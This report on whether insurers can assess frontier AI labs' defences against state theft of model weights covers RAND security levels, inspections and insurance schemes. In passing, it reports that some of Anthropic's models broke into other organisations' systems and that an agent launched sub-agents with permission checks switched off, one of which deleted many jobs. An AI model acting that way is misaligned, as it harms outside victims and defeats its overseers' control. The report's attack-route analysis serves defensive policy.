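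Insurers do cover some risks with very little history by relying on engineers' judgement, but experts disagree about how to stop the most capable attackers. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should require and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An underwriter who hired two of these experts to assess the same lab could receive opposite answers.

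Attackers also respond to defences, as the criminal group Akira did when it began its campaign against SonicWall devices. But a criminal who meets a good defence can usually move on to an easier company, while a state that wants one lab's weights has to find another way in. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, including bribing employees, placing a spy among job applicants and tampering with equipment before delivery. It judged eight feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers.

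Suppose a lab has blocked nine of the ten routes to its weights. A criminal who knows only one of the ten, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of getting in. A state that can try all ten will get in. If the lab had blocked only five, the criminal's chance would be 50% and the state would still get in. Going from five blocked routes to nine therefore cuts the criminal's chance by 80% but doesn't stop the state, although it may slow it down.

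An underwriter's score adds up the controls a company has, which suits it to assessing the risk from criminals. But a state's success depends on the weakest remaining route into the company. RAND similarly warns that extra protection against malicious software doesn't compensate for gaps in physical security or staff vetting.

Measuring security by what an attack would cost can also be misleading. In RAND's example, someone estimates that a way to take control of a computer through its browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That price might deter a criminal with a small budget. But a state may already have the tool from an earlier operation and could reuse it at very little cost, although each use risks exposing it.

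### What ordinary controls do against a state

Controls that stop criminals can also hinder a state, because spies use simple methods when these work. RAND notes that Operation Aurora, which took trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies, succeeded through targeted phishing. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing algorithmic insights, the experts judged exposed passwords, badly configured systems and social engineering feasible even for OC1 attackers. If a lab leaves these routes open, a state can steal its secrets without using more advanced methods.

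How much a control helps depends on whether it makes copying harder or only limits the damage after a disruption.

| Control | Against ransomware | Against a state copying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | Help the victim recover without paying | No help, since the original is still there |
| Fast patching | Closes flaws that many gangs use | Forces the state to spend a secret flaw or find another route |
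| Phishing-resistant login on every account | Makes stolen passwords much less useful | Forces the state to hijack a device or recruit an insider |
| Fewer exposed systems | Gives gangs fewer ways in | Leaves fewer places to attack and more time to guard each one |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Can stop an attack before encryption | May catch a careless intruder, but a skilled one tries to look like normal activity |
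| Phishing training | Prevents some intrusions | Little help against a bribed or planted employee |

Patching, strong logins and a small attack surface are probably the most useful of these to a verifier. Woods and Seymour ranked a smaller attack surface and fast patching highest in their review of insurance studies, and RAND calls reducing the attack surface the key theme of SL3. Backups are probably the least useful, although most application forms include questions about them.

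Insurance evidence can help rule out strong security against state-level attackers, but it can't confirm that a lab has it. Under RAND's security levels, a lab at SL4 has, by definition, all the controls of SL1, including multi-factor authentication. A lab without multi-factor authentication therefore doesn't meet the SL4 benchmark, but a lab with it could be at any level from SL1 upwards.

Suppose one lab in five could withstand most OC4 operations, and that 99% of these strong labs and 80% of the others would pass an insurer's checks of basic security. Passing would raise the chance that a lab is strong from 20% to only about 24%, while failing would lower it to about 1%. A failure is much more informative, but most labs would pass.

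A failed check can also mislead. RAND presents its levels as benchmarks rather than a compliance standard, and accepts that a lab might reach the same security in a different way. Labs may also protect some assets much better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an organisation that might aim for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its algorithmic insights. An external scan of such a lab would mostly examine its ordinary systems, so an outdated program on its conference website would be very weak evidence about the safety of its weights. The scan would miss a far more worrying weakness, such as an administrator being able to reach the weights with only a password.

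## What an underwriter could learn about a frontier lab

Frontier labs already buy cyber insurance, so some underwriters have presumably seen at least a lab's application form. Brokers say AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Labs don't seem to have published how much cyber cover they have, who sells it or which war exclusion it contains.

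### Insurance for theft and insurance for what models do

Most public reporting is about insurance for harm that AI models cause. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the broker Aon had helped OpenAI arrange up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to a summary by the Greek news site Liberal.gr, OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself and had discussed forming a captive insurer. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks.

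The $300 million figure is uncertain because sources disagreed about the amount, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). In any case, it would be small next to the potential cost of the lawsuits OpenAI faced, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put in the billions. Those lawsuits included copyright claims from authors and The New York Times and a wrongful-death suit over a teenager's suicide. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

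Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder. If intruders copy a lab's weights, for example, its cyber policy may pay for investigators and lawyers. When a lab's own model breaks into another company, the lab's costs come mainly from lawsuits. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic has disclosed such break-ins by four of its models.

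A lab's AI policy and its general liability policy could both fail to cover harm that a stolen model later causes. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That presumably excludes whatever a thief does with the model. A general liability policy may exclude AI too. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 US states.

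Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit" of the technology, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Munich Re, for example, sells up to $50 million of cover for model errors. Such a simulation might show how often a customer-service model invents a refund policy, but it can't show whether a spy could copy the model.

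No insurer is publicly known to have assessed a frontier lab's defences against state-level attackers. One may have done so privately, but the lab would have a good reason to disclose the result only if it passed.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that state-backed attackers or its own insiders might gain access to its confidential data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Someone might get a job there under a false identity, or an outsider might pressure an employee. Anthropic also wrote that the insurance industry as a whole might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes Anthropic as adding that it might be unable to get cover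 for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

The warnings about attackers are weak evidence of how good Anthropic's security is. Companies going public routinely list many risks, and even a bank with excellent security would probably mention state hackers. The remark about expertise is more useful, because it comes from a potential customer who doubts that insurers know enough to judge the risk. But it concerns harm from AI in general, not the theft of weights.

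Anthropic's security policies are more specific. In a 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic defined a security standard called ASL-3, which required the company to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal model weights. The standard had always excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

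Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a similar limit, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown flaws, and it says that no other frontier developer can stop them either. Anthropic knows its own defences better than its rivals', so its statement about itself is the stronger evidence.

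Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 once models pass certain thresholds, such as the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unconditionally on its own. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) hopes to remain highly protected against "most attackers" but declines to promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

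In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move to isolated networks within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run models in such environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the physical security they would need.

A company's admission of weakness is easier to believe than a claim of strength, because the admission may drive customers away. An underwriter therefore doesn't need an inspection to learn whether Anthropic can keep out the most capable states. An inspection would be more useful for measuring how far short a lab falls, or for checking the claim if a lab one day says it can keep those states out.

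### A good application from a vulnerable lab

Imagine a lab with 4,000 employees that rents computers from four companies and keeps a copy of its best model with each. Its security chief fills in a typical questionnaire truthfully. The lab requires multi-factor authentication on every account, patches serious flaws within seven days, tests its backups and has specialists monitoring alerts day and night. An external scan finds few exposed systems and nothing out of date. The lab has made no claims in ten years. Most underwriters would probably consider it one of their best applicants.

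The lab could still be an easy target for a state. For example, a maintenance engineer at one of the four data-centre companies might be able to copy a disk without anyone else's approval. Every answer on the form would still be true, and the scan can't reach the disk. The lab itself might not know that the engineer has this access.

The ten years without a claim add very little evidence about the lab's security. Suppose a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing a weak lab's weights and a 2% chance of stealing a strong lab's. Suppose also that only one theft in 20 leads to a claim, because labs rarely notice thefts and the costs often stay below the retention.

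| | Weak lab | Strong lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft in ten years | 89% | 18% |
| Chance of no claim in ten years | 90% | 99% |

An underwriter who first thought the lab was equally likely to be weak or strong should now put the chance that it is strong at about 52%. If every theft led to a claim, the same record would raise that chance to 88%. Even then, much of the record would be out of date, because states had far less reason to steal AI models ten years ago.

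A form written for labs would be better than a standard one, but it would share some of the same problems. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights, according to ai.rud.is. They include limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access to the weights, and physical security keys for logging in. If an underwriter asked about all ten, Anthropic could truthfully answer yes each time. But the company attached caveats to six of them and removed those caveats from the public version without showing which six controls they applied to. The caveats could be trivial, or they could describe a real gap, such as a control that doesn't yet cover one of the data centres.

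After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about questions the company had not fully answered. An insurer could at least refuse to sell a policy until the lab answered its questions.

### What an inspection would have to examine

To learn more, the underwriter would have to look inside the lab and some of its suppliers. Six areas matter most for the theft of weights.

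**Weight storage.** A form would show whether the lab encrypts its weights and separates the systems holding them from the rest of its network. A scan should find nothing, because a well-run lab keeps those systems off the public internet. Neither would reveal how many copies of the weights exist, and every data centre that runs the model needs one. The underwriter would need a list of all the copies, checked against each cloud provider's storage records. It would also need to test the limits on outgoing data, for example by having someone try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights.

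**Privileged access.** A connection to the lab's login system could show which administrators use a second factor, but it could easily miss emergency accounts and AI agents. In a case from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An underwriter would need a list of every person, program and agent able to read the model weights, along with the approvals for a sample of past accesses. To test whether the two-person rule works, a trusted administrator could try to copy the weights without a second person.

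**Insider vetting.** A lab can truthfully say it checks every employee's background even if many other people use its systems. Until April 2026, about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors screened people inadequately, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Using a model is very different from being able to copy its weights. But Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so an underwriter who asked only about employees would have missed most of the people with access to its models.

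Background checks also can't identify an honest employee whom a state will later blackmail. The underwriter could ask to see vetting files, or ask a government to confirm that it has vetted everyone with access to the weights. Evidence that no one, however senior, can copy the weights alone would be more reassuring than either.

**Hardware supply chain.** The lab could name reputable suppliers on a form, but neither the form nor a scan would show whether someone had tampered with a server on its way to the data centre. In 2024, Anthropic planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers, but that would not protect servers that a cloud company buys. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

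An underwriter would need delivery records from these companies and proof that each server's built-in software matches the manufacturer's version. Specialists would also have to take some servers apart. If someone had altered one in every 1,000 servers, specialists who dismantled 50 at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding an altered one.

The underwriter might receive a certificate showing that an auditor had reviewed a data centre's security. It probably couldn't tell from this whether a repair worker could reach the lab's servers unaccompanied at night. To find out, it would need unannounced visits and staged break-ins at every site that holds the lab's model weights, and each site's owner would have to agree.

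That could involve many owners. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes figures showing that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and up to $86 billion with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic says its newer computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic in AI and have other customers to protect, so they may not welcome inspectors from Anthropic's insurer.

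**Detection.** A form can show that someone watches for alerts, but not whether that person would notice a theft that breaks nothing. Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because one of them deleted the jobs. If it had quietly copied a file, nobody might have known. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, points out that Anthropic also missed its models' break-ins until it reviewed old test records after an incident at OpenAI. These were failures to monitor AI models rather than human intruders, but an underwriter would have reason to ask whether the lab's other monitoring was any better.

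A fast response time can mislead an underwriter. In April 2026, contractors at outside vendors obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the two weeks of access are more relevant to the risk of theft.

The best evidence would come from tests in which a hired team tries to copy fake weights and the defenders don't know that a test is happening. If the defenders caught ten out of ten attempts, the share of similar attempts they would catch in the long run could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A foreign intelligence service might also use methods that the hired team doesn't know.

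### The case for a bespoke inspection

An inspection on this scale would be far too expensive for most policyholders, who are numerous and mostly pay small premiums. It could be affordable for frontier labs, because there are only a few of them and they are very rich.

A team of 15 specialists could spend two months a year at each of five labs. If each specialist cost $600,000 a year and equipment and travel added $6 million, the team would cost $15 million a year, or $3 million per lab. A lab that bought $1 billion of cover at a 3% premium would pay $30 million, so the inspection would take up a tenth of the premium. The lab could also pay for the inspection separately; Anthropic, for example, had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026.

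Labs want more insurance than they can get. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company benefits if people believe this, but Anthropic's prospectus and the reports about OpenAI also describe a shortage. Scarcity helped insurers impose stricter requirements on ordinary companies in 2021 and 2022, so it might persuade a lab to accept an inspection it would otherwise refuse. Labs that plan to sell shares also have investors to reassure. Anthropic has already committed to giving embedded evaluators deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, so letting in an insurer's specialists would now be a smaller step.

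The inspectors could be useful without years of claims data. If they found that one engineer acting alone could copy the weights, everyone would understand the problem, and the insurer could refuse cover until the lab fixed it. A good inspection would provide far better evidence of a lab's security effort than a form or a scan, and it could expose a false claim that the lab can resist an attack by a state.

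### Why insurers might still not do it

The shortage that would give insurers bargaining power is mainly of liability cover. A lab that wants $1 billion of protection against copyright or injury lawsuits may see no reason to let its insurer inspect a data centre. The insurer may see no reason to inspect one either, unless it expects a stolen model to lead to lawsuits it would have to pay for. Otherwise it would spend $3 million a year investigating a loss its policy mostly doesn't cover.

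There are also too few comparable labs for insurers to learn from claims which findings predict losses, so they would depend on experts' estimates. If one expert puts a lab's yearly chance of losing its weights at 2% and another puts it at 20%, the fair premium for a $50 million insured loss is $1 million by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. The insurer could charge $10 million to be safe, but the price would then reflect the insurer's uncertainty as much as the lab's security.

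Insurers would struggle to find the right inspectors. One insurer told Schwarcz and colleagues that most of its competitors wouldn't know how to read a forensic report, and assessing whether a lab could resist an intelligence service takes much more specialised knowledge. Insurers could hire former intelligence officers, but labs and governments want the same people.

Some knowledge of how states conduct cyberattacks is classified, and few underwriters are likely to have the security clearance to see it. An inspector with a clearance might conclude that a lab was vulnerable but be unable to explain why to the colleague who sets the price. Many large insurers and reinsurers are British, German or Swiss, which could make it harder for them to receive classified American information.

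The findings would be dangerous because a team that inspected every lab would hold instructions for stealing each lab's weights. A state might find it easier to break into the insurer than into the labs. If a broker, ten insurers and a reinsurer all received the findings, and a state had a 3% chance per year of reading each one's files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 31% a year.

Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, although it shares the full version with all its full-time employees. Inspectors could keep their notes at the lab and give the insurers only a verdict. That would be safer, but the other insurers in the tower would have to trust one team's judgement without seeing its reasons.

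A lab might also have legal reasons to avoid written findings. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors and officers by citing a safety problem reported internally. He was discussing a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls, but a detailed list of unfixed security weaknesses could raise a similar worry. Lawyers already discourage written reports after ordinary breaches.

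A lab that dislikes the terms can also insure itself. A $300 million loss would be less than 0.3% of the cash Anthropic held in mid-2026. Not all of that cash is available, because the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. A court judgment of several billion dollars would hurt, but Anthropic could easily pay for investigators and lawyers after a theft. Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models, have already used captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure).

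The labs with the worst security would have the strongest reason to refuse an inspection, but some careful labs would probably refuse too.

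## Arrangements that would give insurers better evidence

In some industries, best known among them steam boilers and nuclear power, insurers send engineers to inspect a dangerous system before they cover it and repeatedly afterwards. Researchers and companies have proposed arrangements that could bring similar scrutiny to AI companies, although most of these proposals deal more with what AI models do than with the risk that they are stolen.

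### Boilers and reactors

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were killing people in factories and on steamboats. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion and cracks and checked the safety valves, and an owner who refused to repair a dangerous boiler could lose coverage. From 1915, inspectors could also use a common boiler code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Many US states now require regular boiler inspections and let insurers' qualified staff carry them out.

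Nuclear power needed more help from government. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and promised government support above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the cover the law requires.

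ANI employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. Their findings go into an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout cites research showing that this factor correlates with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This suggests that the inspectors notice much the same problems as other experts. There have been too few serious accidents to show whether badly rated plants have more of them.

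Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government study had estimated one every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers may have been right partly by luck, since they charge extra for uncertainty and their premiums therefore imply a higher risk than they actually expect.

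American Nuclear Insurers covers up to $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators have to contribute. According to the NRC, the federal regulator, each can owe up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total for the 95 reactors in the scheme. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost every other operator a lot of money.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout (2026) says that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But federal inspectors and an industry safety body also examined the plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

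Only some of the conditions that helped these insurers apply to the theft of model weights.

| Condition | Boilers and reactors | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can see the hazard | Mostly, as with a corroded plate or a faulty valve | Partly: they can test access controls but may miss a planted employee |
| Everyone notices a disaster | Yes | No |
| Experts share a standard | Yes | Partly: RAND has published benchmarks, but experts disagree about the highest levels |
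| The insurer could lose a lot | Yes, up to $500 million per reactor site | Usually not, because policies don't pay for the value of the weights |
| The law requires cover or inspection | Yes, cover for reactors and inspection for many boilers | No general duty to insure |
| Each policyholder justifies a costly inspection | Yes for reactors | Yes |

Spies also differ from corrosion in that they can find out what inspectors check and choose a different route. Trout accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate crime. They have had some success with kidnapping, which he attributes partly to the small number of companies in that market. But insurers find out when a kidnapping has happened, which may not be true of spying.

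### Cover that depends on an audit

An insurer without its own inspectors can require an outside audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, does this for businesses that sell or use AI agents. It covers them only if they are certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of agents, and third parties repeat the tests every quarter. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this arrangement. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

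*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC led, recommends that other insurers take a similar approach by running or requiring performance tests and red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a system fail, and using the scores in setting prices. The report calls these scores "quasi-actuarial data" because they would partly stand in for claims records. It argues that claims records will always be out of date because AI is changing so quickly.

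The idea suits weight theft well because insurers have almost no claims to learn from. A team that tries to copy a dummy file can produce evidence in a week that claims might not produce in 20 years. The report also suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would conflict with the approach of the lawyers who prefer not to have one written.

AIUC sells the kind of cover the report recommends. The report's co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though it says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor in AIUC (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). If AIUC ever certified Anthropic's security, outsiders would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

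The main objection to audit-based cover is that companies may learn to pass the audit without becoming safer. An agent's certificate can also leave out the security of the underlying model. A company that builds an agent usually rents that model from a lab and never holds the weights, so its agent could pass every reliability test while a spy copies the model from the lab's data centre.

A standard for weight theft would therefore need its own tests, and labs would have to give auditors far more access. Evaluators already have trouble getting access to some models. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re asks how insurers can judge the risk from a model such as Mythos when its developer withholds it from the people who would normally evaluate it.

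In this arrangement the auditor produces the evidence, but the insurer can make it more useful. The insurer can reject an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Unlike an auditor whose work is finished, it can also use the policy to require the lab to keep the audited controls in place, as Columbia Casualty did with Cottage Health, and refuse to pay if the lab later switches them off.

### Licensed verifiers

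A CSIS paper recommends that governments license independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. The results would have legal consequences. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this approach, paid for the research.

A Connecticut law allows the state, from July 2027, to license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for harms in the category that the verifier checked. A plaintiff could overturn this presumption only with strong evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier.

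The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026, is the proposal most relevant to frontier labs. Developers of cutting-edge models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed verifier to check them every six months. The verifier would see unredacted documents, assess the company's safety framework and report any serious weakness. For Anthropic, that framework includes its policy on protecting model weights. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

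The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when issuers of bad debt could shop around for a good rating. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the bills in both states ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

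These rules help, but there are so few frontier labs that a verifier might still depend on one or two for much of its income, even if none of its staff owned shares in them. The licensing agency or an insurer could choose each lab's verifier instead.

CSIS also points out that an insurer relying on a verifier "still has its own money behind the policy", and so has a reason to distrust a lenient one. This argument is good for risks that the policy covers but much weaker for the theft of weights, where the insurer has little at stake. Ohio's presumption would weaken it further, because a lab that is harder to sue costs less to insure, which gives its insurer less reason to check the verifier's work.

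If the federal draft became law, the government would get regular evidence about labs whether or not an insurer took part. An insurer could still give labs a financial reason to fix problems by a deadline. For example, if a verifier reported that a lab's emergency accounts were poorly protected, the insurer could raise the premium at the next renewal unless the lab had fixed the problem. The insurer would first need permission to read the report.

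### A backstop held in reserve

CSIS also proposes a federal backstop, a promise that the government will help pay for losses too large for private insurers. It suggests layers like those in nuclear insurance. In a version taken from the AIUC-led report, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover further losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would help pay for losses beyond that.

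CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for better data before putting it into effect. To collect that data, it would begin with a database of AI incidents, where companies could report ordinary failures anonymously but would have to report the most serious ones. Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, support mandatory collection of incident data.

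The database would help less with stolen weights. CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more safely than cyberattacks, because attackers learn little from hearing that a model invented a medical code. But stealing weights is a cyberattack, and a detailed report of one theft could help someone commit another. The database would also miss thefts that nobody noticed.

Critics of backstops worry that companies and insurers will take more risks if taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes. The AIUC-led report itself warns that the American terrorism scheme is in practice a subsidy, according to CSIS. Layers reduce this danger because the industry pays first.

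For a verifier, the larger problem is that a backstop produces no evidence by itself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking which obstacle to insurance each scheme removes. A backstop caps the loss an insurer could face, but it doesn't help anyone assess a lab's security unless the government makes inspection a condition of joining.

The trigger would also need careful wording. CSIS wants the law to define a type of model failure and a threshold for total losses. If a state stole a model in 2027 and used it to attack hospitals in 2029, the model would have worked as the thief intended, so the attack might not count as a model failure.

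### Making labs pay for one another's failures

Trout thinks labs will not buy enough cover for catastrophes unless the law makes them. He compares two versions of compulsory insurance. In the weaker one, many AI companies have to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. He predicts that insurers would compete on price and wait for claims, and that the largest companies would use their captive insurers.

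He prefers a duty to insure that applies only to the few companies at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. A lab would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer other than its own captive. This most directly addresses the problem that a rich lab can refuse an inspection and insure itself.

Such cover would be expensive if anyone sold it. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit each year, so a $300 million limit would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects catastrophic AI cover to cost 6% to 10%, or $18 million to $30 million for the same limit. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

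The labs could then form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Reactor operators already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside the ANI pool. If the labs could not agree, the government could make insurers set up a pool instead. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual would and to do somewhat less to prevent losses.

Sharing losses through a mutual weakens each member's incentive to invest in security, but gives the other members a reason to demand that it does. As a simplified example, suppose five labs share every loss equally, and one of them could spend $30 million a year on a control that cuts its yearly chance of a $2 billion loss by two percentage points. The control would save the group $40 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But the lab itself would save only $8 million, so it would not buy the control on its own. The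 other four would save $32 million between them, so they should insist on the control, as long as they can check whether the lab has put it in place.

So a mutual gives labs a strong reason to want evidence about each other. It would hire inspectors, and Trout suggests that labs could also lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done for their industry. But a lab may not want an engineer from its closest rival to learn how it stores its weights. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, while power companies have often sold electricity in different regions. The mutual could instead rely on permanent staff who are barred from working for any lab for some years after they leave, though they would be hard to recruit.

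The members might also agree to be lenient with one another. Trout notes that where courts judge a company by its industry's usual practice, a monopoly insurer can keep claims low by keeping that practice undemanding. He prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, along with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

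Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout replies that insurers can still set conditions, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage reckless growth. That may be enough to reduce harm, but an outsider could not use a premium based on size to judge how well a lab protects its weights.

Compulsory insurance might not cover weight theft, depending on how lawmakers wrote the requirement. Trout's examples of what it should cover include failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological or nuclear weapons. A theft would cost the insurer money only if the lab had to pay for what the thief did with the model. The victims would have to show which model caused the harm, perhaps years later, and Trout concedes that insurance works badly when harm appears late or its cause is hard to trace.

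Trout works for AIUC, which could profit if more AI companies had to buy insurance, and he is the corresponding author of the AIUC-led report. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it. His views did take shape earlier, since *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) had already drawn lessons for AI from nuclear insurance and argued for compulsory cover. But three of the main works in favour of these arrangements have the same lead author, and CSIS draws heavily on one of them, so they should not count as four independent judgements.

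### A government partner

A government could tell an insurer what foreign intelligence services can do, which the insurer could not learn from any of these schemes. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their research for RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

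In the most voluntary option that Mitch and colleagues describe, the government would share intelligence with labs and give them more access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. In the strictest, Congress would create an agency that could inspect labs in person, test their defences and suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues think only this option would achieve a high level of security against states, but they also expect it to cost the industry most.

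An insurer could join either arrangement by making cover depend on the government's verdict. Inspectors with security clearances could tell the insurer only whether the lab had passed, so the details would stay out of the insurer's files.

A good government test could be much more informative than an ordinary underwriter's checks. Suppose again that one lab in five could withstand most OC4 operations, the kind that many intelligence agencies can run. If 90% of these strong labs and 20% of the others passed, a pass would raise the chance that a lab was strong from 20% to about 53%, compared with 24% for the basic checks described earlier. The improvement would come entirely from the government's test, so an outsider could learn just as much if the government published the result.

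A government verdict would have its own weaknesses. The insurer could not easily appeal it. An intelligence agency might avoid testing a method that it uses itself, because the lab would then learn how to block it. Officials might also hesitate to fail a lab whose models their own departments rely on.

An insurer adds more when the government has less power over the lab. If testing is voluntary, the lab can ignore a bad result, and an insurer that refused to renew the lab's policy would at least penalize it for doing so. The threat of a higher premium adds little when the government can suspend the lab's operations.

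Government money could also restore some of the cover that war exclusions remove. *A Public Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop*, by BENS, a group of business executives interested in national security, proposes a federal reinsurance pool for cyberattacks that those exclusions affect. Private insurers would still assess the applicants. But the proposal is mainly concerned with losses from business interruption, and a state that copies a model doesn't interrupt the developer's business.

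### How much the insurer must stand to lose

An insurer's money improves an inspection done by someone else only if the insurer could lose enough to care about the result. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each year of stealing a weak lab's weights and a 1% chance of stealing a strong lab's, and that labs notice half of all thefts. If the policy pays $2 million towards investigating a theft the lab notices, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year for the weak lab and $10,000 for the strong one. It would lose money by spending $3 million to find out which lab was the weak one.

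If the policy instead paid a fixed $500 million for a proven theft, the expected payments would be $25 million and $2.5 million. The same inspection would then be well worth its cost, and the insurer would have good reason to reject a careless auditor. Some AI insurance already pays based on a measured result. Munich Re's aiSure, for example, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

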